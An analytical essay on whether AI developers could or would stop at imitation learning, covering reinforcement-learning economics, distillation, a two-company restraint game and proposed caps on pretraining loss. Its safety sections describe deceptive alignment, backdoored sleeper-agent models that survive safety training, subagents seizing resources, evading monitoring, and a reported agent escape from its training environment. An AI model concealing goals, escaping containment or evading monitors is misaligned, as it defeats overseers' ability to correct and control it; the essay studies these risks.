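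These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says, and bits differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment may contain many useless bits, while a model needs only one bit to learn whether its proof was right. A developer can also get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit. AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem because its search gave the network a target for every move as well as a result for the game.

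Ord guesses that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at a narrow task, but that the gains don't spread to other subjects as they do with pretraining. DeepMind had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. If he is right, a developer has to pay separately for each new line of work, which is consistent with the market for training environments. Companies would also push models beyond human ability only in subjects with enough revenue to cover the cost.

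In a second essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated that developers would have to increase reinforcement learning about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation, which had taken about a hundred times more pretraining. By two published estimates, a model improves about as much when it uses a thousand times more computation to answer. Charts from OpenAI's o1 and o3 suggested to Ord that reinforcement learning has to increase by twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement, six instead of three.

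Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts contain too little data to support this. On the o1 charts, 100 times more computation when answering raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. But the charts had only a few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. In another study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. A reader of Ord's essay also pointed out that if reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, it starts far behind, but each further tenfold increase still brings the same gain. The gains would be smaller only if the inefficiency got worse as training went on. That may happen as tasks get longer, but the figure of 10,000 doesn't show it.

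Ord also worries that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models write longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses them. Epoch AI agrees that this is true of new models but finds that the cost of a given level of ability then falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and the total cost had dropped to about a third. Part of the fall comes from distillation, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than they are.

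### Is human-level work profitable enough?

A company can make a great deal of money from AI that doesn't surpass human ability. Suppose an agent attempts a programming task that takes an engineer an hour and a half, at $100 an hour. The agent writes a million tokens per attempt, at $15 per million, and succeeds half the time. If a test catches the failures, each success costs about $30, compared with $150 for the engineer. A company could sell this service for years and leave the search for superhuman methods to others.

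This would suit a seller with no close competitors. In a crowded market, rivals offering the same work push the price from near $150 towards $30. If costs then fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a year later the same task costs $3 to $6. Customers get the saving, and the seller earns a good margin only on work that its rivals can't yet do. So human-level automation can be enormously valuable to the economy and still give a developer little reason to stop there. Sellers whose customers can't easily leave are less exposed to this pressure. Gwern expects other factors, including regulation and the fear of rare disasters, to slow the adoption of agents without removing the pressure.

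### Would anyone abandon a method that pays?

A profitable method also draws chips and researchers away from untried ones. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay addressed to people who think AGI is far off because language models can't reach it, Scott Alexander writes that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. But he thinks this will cause little delay. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it left off. He adds that they will have the computing power to scale up a new idea at once, whereas it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT.

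Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. If $t$ years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, one version of the rule puts the chance of waiting more than $x$ further years at

$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander gives the same figures in his essay and concludes that even people who insist that a new paradigm is needed should take the next three to five years seriously.

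The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait for an advance comparable to the transformer will be longer than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the wait for one comparable to deep learning will be longer than 48. Alexander thinks these estimates are, if anything, too long, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI can increasingly help them. But his own list of landmarks has none between 1967 and 2010. The formula doesn't account for how hard the missing idea is, so it gives us little reason to expect the idea soon, though it is a reason not to be confident that the wait will be long.

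Some readers found the essay persuasive. One, who had been relying on Byrnes's argument about continual learning, wrote that the picture of every company turning to research at once left no escape. Another thought economics explained the absence of continual learning better than any technical obstacle did. A developer that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let each customer's copy keep learning, since the customer would have to start again after every upgrade. A third replied that the second may have greatly undervalued continual learning, because a system capable of it might lead quickly to superintelligence.

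The quick recovery Alexander describes depends on companies already having the right idea among their proposals. Byrnes also expects rapid progress once someone finds the right idea, but he thinks nobody has found it yet, so companies can't yet spend money on scaling it up.

Investors have meanwhile funded some of the alternatives that the large companies neglect. LeCun's company AMI Labs, a bet against autoregressive models, raised $1.03 billion, according to auryth's *Beyond scaling*. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience, and press reports in early 2026 said he was seeking about $1 billion. The three sums total around $5 billion, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's projected spending on research and development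 computing for 2026 alone. This comparison understates what the new companies can do, because early experiments need far less computation than a finished product. Sutskever also said that the large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers.

Of the three companies, only Silver's is clearly based on the claim that systems must learn from the consequences of their actions, not just by imitating people. LeCun's models also learn by prediction, but they predict how the world behaves, not only what people write. Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing about its method. The companies' funding shows that some investors think a better method may exist and would be worth a great deal, but it isn't evidence that any of the methods work.

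### Copying the leader

A company that gets beyond imitation may still lose its advantage, because competitors can distil its model by training their own on its outputs. Suppose a new ability costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $150 million a month, but only while nobody else has it. If rivals need a year to match it, the developer takes in $1.8 billion and makes a profit of $800 million. If they can copy it in four months, the developer takes in $600 million and loses $400 million.

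In 2023, distillation looked like a weak threat. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters often judged the copies about as good as the original. But more targeted tests found that the copies had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well. They imitated ChatGPT's confident style but lacked its knowledge. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

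Distillation has since become more powerful. The small model that Yue and colleagues tested, for example, gained abilities from DeepSeek-R1 that its base model lacked. This is probably partly because a reasoning model's output includes the steps as well as the conclusion, so a student model can learn a procedure from it. The base models are also much stronger than those of 2023.

By 2026, American companies and officials had accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models. Distillation is also a standard technique, so the accusation alone doesn't show how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from copying.

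The 2023 experiments suggest that copying can't explain all of the Chinese developers' success, since it did little for a weak base model and these developers had strong ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* credits DeepSeek with design improvements that let it train the best open base model of its day with a tenth of the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3. A base model that strong can improve more from a few million good answers than the small models of 2023 could, so good pretraining and copying probably reinforced each other.

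Distillation makes an advance less profitable, but it also gives the leader a reason to keep advancing, because cheap copies take away the profit from last year's models. A follower that only copies has to wait for somebody else to make the next advance. The incentive to advance therefore depends largely on how long a lead lasts. A developer can extend its lead by hiding its models' reasoning from customers, or by keeping its best model private and selling discoveries made with it, since competitors can't train on outputs they can't see. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results from models more capable than any they sell.

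## Could developers choose to stop at imitation?

All the leading developers now train their models with reinforcement learning, so stopping at imitation would mean going back. o3 outperforms GPT-4o even though the two predicted text about equally well, which gives some idea of how much capability a company would lose. Some researchers think the loss would be worth it. An imitator learns to do what people do, but a reward specifies only what a system should achieve, and a very capable system might find a method that its developers would never have allowed.

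### Would a good imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of Berkeley and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that AI trained to imitate humans probably won't cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and say very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human, and training pushes an imitator to be a good one. But training a long-term planner with rewards pushes it to be as competent as possible, whether or not it behaves like a person.

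The loss doesn't guarantee this by itself. If a model gives a probability of one in a million to a disastrous action that people never take, its loss at that position rises by only about 0.000001, which is too little to notice. But taking over the world would require a long series of such actions, and if the errors were independent, two in a row would happen only once in a trillion tries. Critics therefore need to explain why the errors would all push in the same direction. Cohen and Hutter answer six proposed reasons, most of which involve some part of the network pursuing its own goals.

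Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that, to predict well, a network may have to decide what to pay attention to, and that a part of it (the subagent) might make those decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so the subagent might try to take control of the world's resources to predict better.

Cohen and Hutter reply that making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, and that the subagent would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. Its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ended in a prediction. A learner that prefers simple explanations will conclude that its choices change only that calculation, although its experience also fits the more complex explanation that they change a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the world. The subagent may still know a lot about the world because that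 helps it predict people, just as someone solving a crossword may need to know facts about Paris without expecting to change Paris by filling in the squares.

This reply works well for a system that only makes predictions. It is weaker for a language model running as an agent, because a program carries out the commands the model writes and puts the results into its context window. Recent training text also contains evidence for the more complicated explanation, in the output of earlier models and in detailed accounts of how developers train and use them.

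*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes another worry, deceptive alignment. Suppose training produces a subagent that has its own goal and knows that it is in training. If it acts differently from a person, training will change its weights and perhaps its goal, so it imitates people faithfully until training ends and only then pursues its goal. Developers might be unable to distinguish such a network from an honest imitator by its training loss.

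Cohen and Hutter doubt that Hubinger and colleagues' argument about reinforcement learning carries over to imitators. They argue that the subagent's task gives it no reason to imagine a world that continues after the next change to its weights. Training should also gradually remove the subagent. To pass as human, the network needs a part that works out what a person would do, and all the subagent does during training is approve that part's answers. "A rock could do that," they write. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve the imitation, and a subagent that can only choose whether to approve answers can't steer those adjustments away from itself. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both the subjects of pictures and the artists in recordings. If its developers then train it only on pictures, it gradually loses the ability to recognise artists.

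Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and is harder to make if the same weights serve both parts. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) also provides some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive a good deal of training. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately taught language models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared, and standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, often failed to remove the behaviour. This weakens the claim that further training would soon erase a hidden goal, though it doesn't show that imitation would create one.

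David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). As Cohen and Hutter restate it, "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler description than "achieve this as a person would". An imitator might therefore model some of the people it copies as acting optimally, and act optimally itself in similar situations. In simple chess endgames, for example, good players nearly always find the best move, so "play the best move" fits their games as well as "play what a person would play". Outside chess, the surest way to achieve a goal might be to seize every available resource.

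Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to explain all of its training data, and most of what people do is clearly not optimal. A model that treated people as ordinary in most situations and as perfect planners in a few would be more complicated. And nobody, including the engineers who make ever smaller chips, has ever behaved optimally in the dangerous sense, which would mean first taking over the world to make success more certain.

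This is a good answer to the fear that an imitator will suddenly become a perfect planner, but it doesn't rule out smaller departures from human behaviour. For example, lowering the temperature made some chess networks stronger than the players they had copied. They improved by making fewer blunders, which is a much smaller change than adopting a new goal.

The argument also covers only extinction, and an accurate imitation of a fraudster would still commit fraud. No human has ever controlled humanity, partly because no human could make a million copies of himself that worked day and night. If a company ran a million copies of an imitator, the group could have a kind of power that no person in the training data had, even if each copy acted just like a decent person.

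### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants AI without goals of its own. But he doesn't want it to imitate people, because people deceive each other and protect themselves, and a capable imitator might do the same. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state an estimate of its uncertainty.

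A Scientist AI differs most clearly from an imitator on questions that people often get wrong. An ideal imitator gives the right answer only as often as people do. A Scientist AI would treat what people wrote as evidence, weigh it against all its other evidence, and might assign the right answer a 99% probability.

Bengio and colleagues want the system to be useful enough that people have less reason to build dangerous agents. It could help scientists by proposing hypotheses and predicting the results of experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. A company could then keep selling agents, which Gwern expected customers to want.

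A guardrail's value depends on where the company sets the limit. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm. If the company's agents took a million actions a day, all just below that limit, they would still cause about 100 serious harms a day. A limit a thousand times stricter would reduce this to one every ten days, but it would block more useful work and require the Scientist AI to estimate very small probabilities accurately.

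The predictor would also be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which action was most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A program could repeat these steps thousands of times an hour. Developers would therefore have to control the system's use as well as its training. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show whether a finished Scientist AI could compete with models trained on rewards.

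### Two companies and a temptation

Even if every company would prefer that all of them stopped at imitation, each might still go further. Suppose two companies share a market. The table shows one company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, depending on what each does.

| | Rival stops at imitation | Rival goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops at imitation | 10 | 3 |
| Company goes further | 14 | 6 |

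Going further earns the company $4 billion more than stopping if its rival stops, and $3 billion more if its rival goes further. The rival faces the same choice, so both go further and each earns $6 billion, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had stopped.

A penalty can change this. Suppose a regulator has probability $d$ of catching a company that goes further, and fines it $F$ billion dollars. If the expected fine, $dF$ billion dollars, is more than $4 billion, stopping is better whatever the rival does. The fine has to be more than $8 billion if the regulator catches half of all violators, and more than $40 billion if it catches one in ten, which the company might be unable to pay. So better monitoring lets a regulator deter companies with smaller fines.

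Monitoring without penalties changes nothing if the companies choose only once. If they choose again every year, each can promise to stop for as long as the other does. A company that breaks the agreement earns an extra $4 billion a year until its rival finds out, and $4 billion a year less than before from then on. Let $\delta$ be how much the company values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, and $k$ the number of years before the rival finds out. Keeping the agreement pays if

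$$\delta^k > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

| Time before the rival finds out | Lowest $\delta$ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.71 |
| 5 years | 0.87 |

Companies normally value next year's money almost as much as this year's. But a company that sees a 40% chance each year of someone gaining an unbeatable lead might use a $\delta$ of about 0.6, because retaliation would no longer matter if the company had already won. The agreement would then hold if the rival found out about a breach within a year, but not if finding out took two years.

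The companies' own actions fit this example fairly well. OpenAI said it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said this came "at a real competitive cost" and argued for shared rules so that cautious developers aren't left behind. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining the model from November to January. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). We expect a company to accept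 a longer wait when its rivals have to wait too.

Restraint may also cost less than the table assumes. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise may have had other causes, but if customers and investors prefer a careful company, stopping could bring in more than the $3 billion in the example. Amodei calls this hope a "race to the top".

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that companies can restrain themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei had compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf replies in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have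 an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

Competition also limits what monitors can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Those conclusions might be enough to support an agreement if rivals trusted METR's judgment, but rivals could not check it themselves.

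### Proposals to cap the loss

The proposals developers made in late 2026 would slow progress or make it conditional on safety, but none would confine developers to imitation. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

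Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set out two principles. First, limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Second, a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They backed perplexity as a measure, and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal therefore gives no value for $d$ or $F$ in the two-company example.

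Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures but objects to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out his reasons. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company could also stay within the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that people wrote, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

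Kaplan's third reason, the one most relevant to imitation, is that companies unable to lower their loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Cohen and Hutter are right, a cap on loss alone would restrict the safer kind of training but not the more dangerous kind.

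Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one rule over another, but the objection doesn't depend on its motives. Mowshowitz, who welcomed OpenAI's figures, also thinks that perplexity misses at least half the picture. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had described a similar problem with laws. Governments were writing rules on the assumption that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Counting computation has since become less reliable too, because better algorithms let companies train strong models with less computation.

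Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability once its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and verify the figures.

To keep developers at imitation, a rule would have to limit reinforcement learning instead. Auditors could check how much computing power a company spends on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how developers allocate their computing power, although this rule would need a breakdown by type of training. Distillation would be a serious loophole, because a company could train a model purely by imitation on the outputs of another model that had learned from rewards. The company would comply with the rule, but Cohen and Hutter's argument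 wouldn't cover its model, which would no longer be imitating people.

### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov estimates that among open models, ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best models. At that rate, if a cap stopped all improvement in loss and everything else continued as before, three years' worth of progress would take roughly 5.8 years. Over Ivanov's range of 35% to 75%, it would take between 4 and 8.6 years.

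Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that half speed might still be better than nothing, or even the right amount. His formula explains about 90% of the variation in the 19 models' scores. Small changes to the method made little difference to his estimate, and larger ones, such as using models from only one company, moved it further but still within the range of error. But he is most doubtful about applying the result to closed models when a cap leaves later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve, which is the case that matters here.

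A cap could speed up or slow down progress at a fixed loss. Companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would speed it up. That is presumably why Ivanov says "at most". But open models have also improved by distillation from stronger closed models, some of which had a lower loss. If every company obeyed the cap, they would stop producing lower-loss models to distill from, and progress might slow down. Gains from reinforcement learning could also become harder to find if the base model never improved. So a cap might slow progress by more than half, though probably not at first.

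### An AI that needs no data centre

All these proposals assume that dangerous AI will come from a few companies with enormous data centres. Byrnes expects it to come from a new kind of learning algorithm that needs about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once someone had worked out how. If so, knowing where all the large data centres are and what they are running would help only a little.

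The example of the two companies shows how much harder this would be. If a regulator could catch only one violator in a thousand, the fine would have to be more than $4 trillion to outweigh a gain of $4 billion. A small group of researchers could never pay that, so the threat wouldn't deter them. Byrnes thinks the important work is done by researchers who try out small models and publish the results, and that governments are so unlikely to regulate this that discussing it is a waste of time.

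He also thinks that campaigns against language models can backfire. Researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present their work as the safe alternative, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it is. A rule that confined language models to imitation might send more money and talent to their projects.

The objection is only as strong as Byrnes's guess about how much computing power the next method will need, and his main evidence for that guess is the human brain. If the method needs even a thousandth of a modern data centre, far fewer groups could afford it, and regulators could track the chips. A limit on language models would also be useful if they turned out to be the dangerous kind of AI after all. Byrnes doesn't expect that, but he admits he could be wrong and doesn't want to discourage others from preparing for it.

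### What people would give up

The best reason to go beyond imitation is that the results could help people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also argues that if careful developers don't build the technology, authoritarian governments may be the only ones to have it, which would put much more than profit at stake. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives new treatments, faster science and better defences against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building smarter AI.

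Imitators could provide some of these benefits. Models trained only to predict text already beat neuroscientists at telling real results from altered ones, and a model that combined what thousands of specialists know might find treatments they had all missed. But the systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 had also learned from rewards, and imitators seem least likely to make discoveries such as a drug that no chemist would have thought of.

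The case for stopping depends on how long the stop lasts. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths worldwide. A two-year delay would then result in 60 million additional deaths, equal to about 0.7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. A twenty-year stop would have to lower it by more than seven points. These thresholds would fall if future generations were counted too. A lower estimate of what imitators can do would make a delay harder to justify.

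Amodei is asking for a slower pace, not a stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. On this view, a delay is only as useful as the safety work people do during it. Someone who expects that work to fail for any system trained on rewards, no matter how much time it is given, has a reason to prefer a permanent stop.
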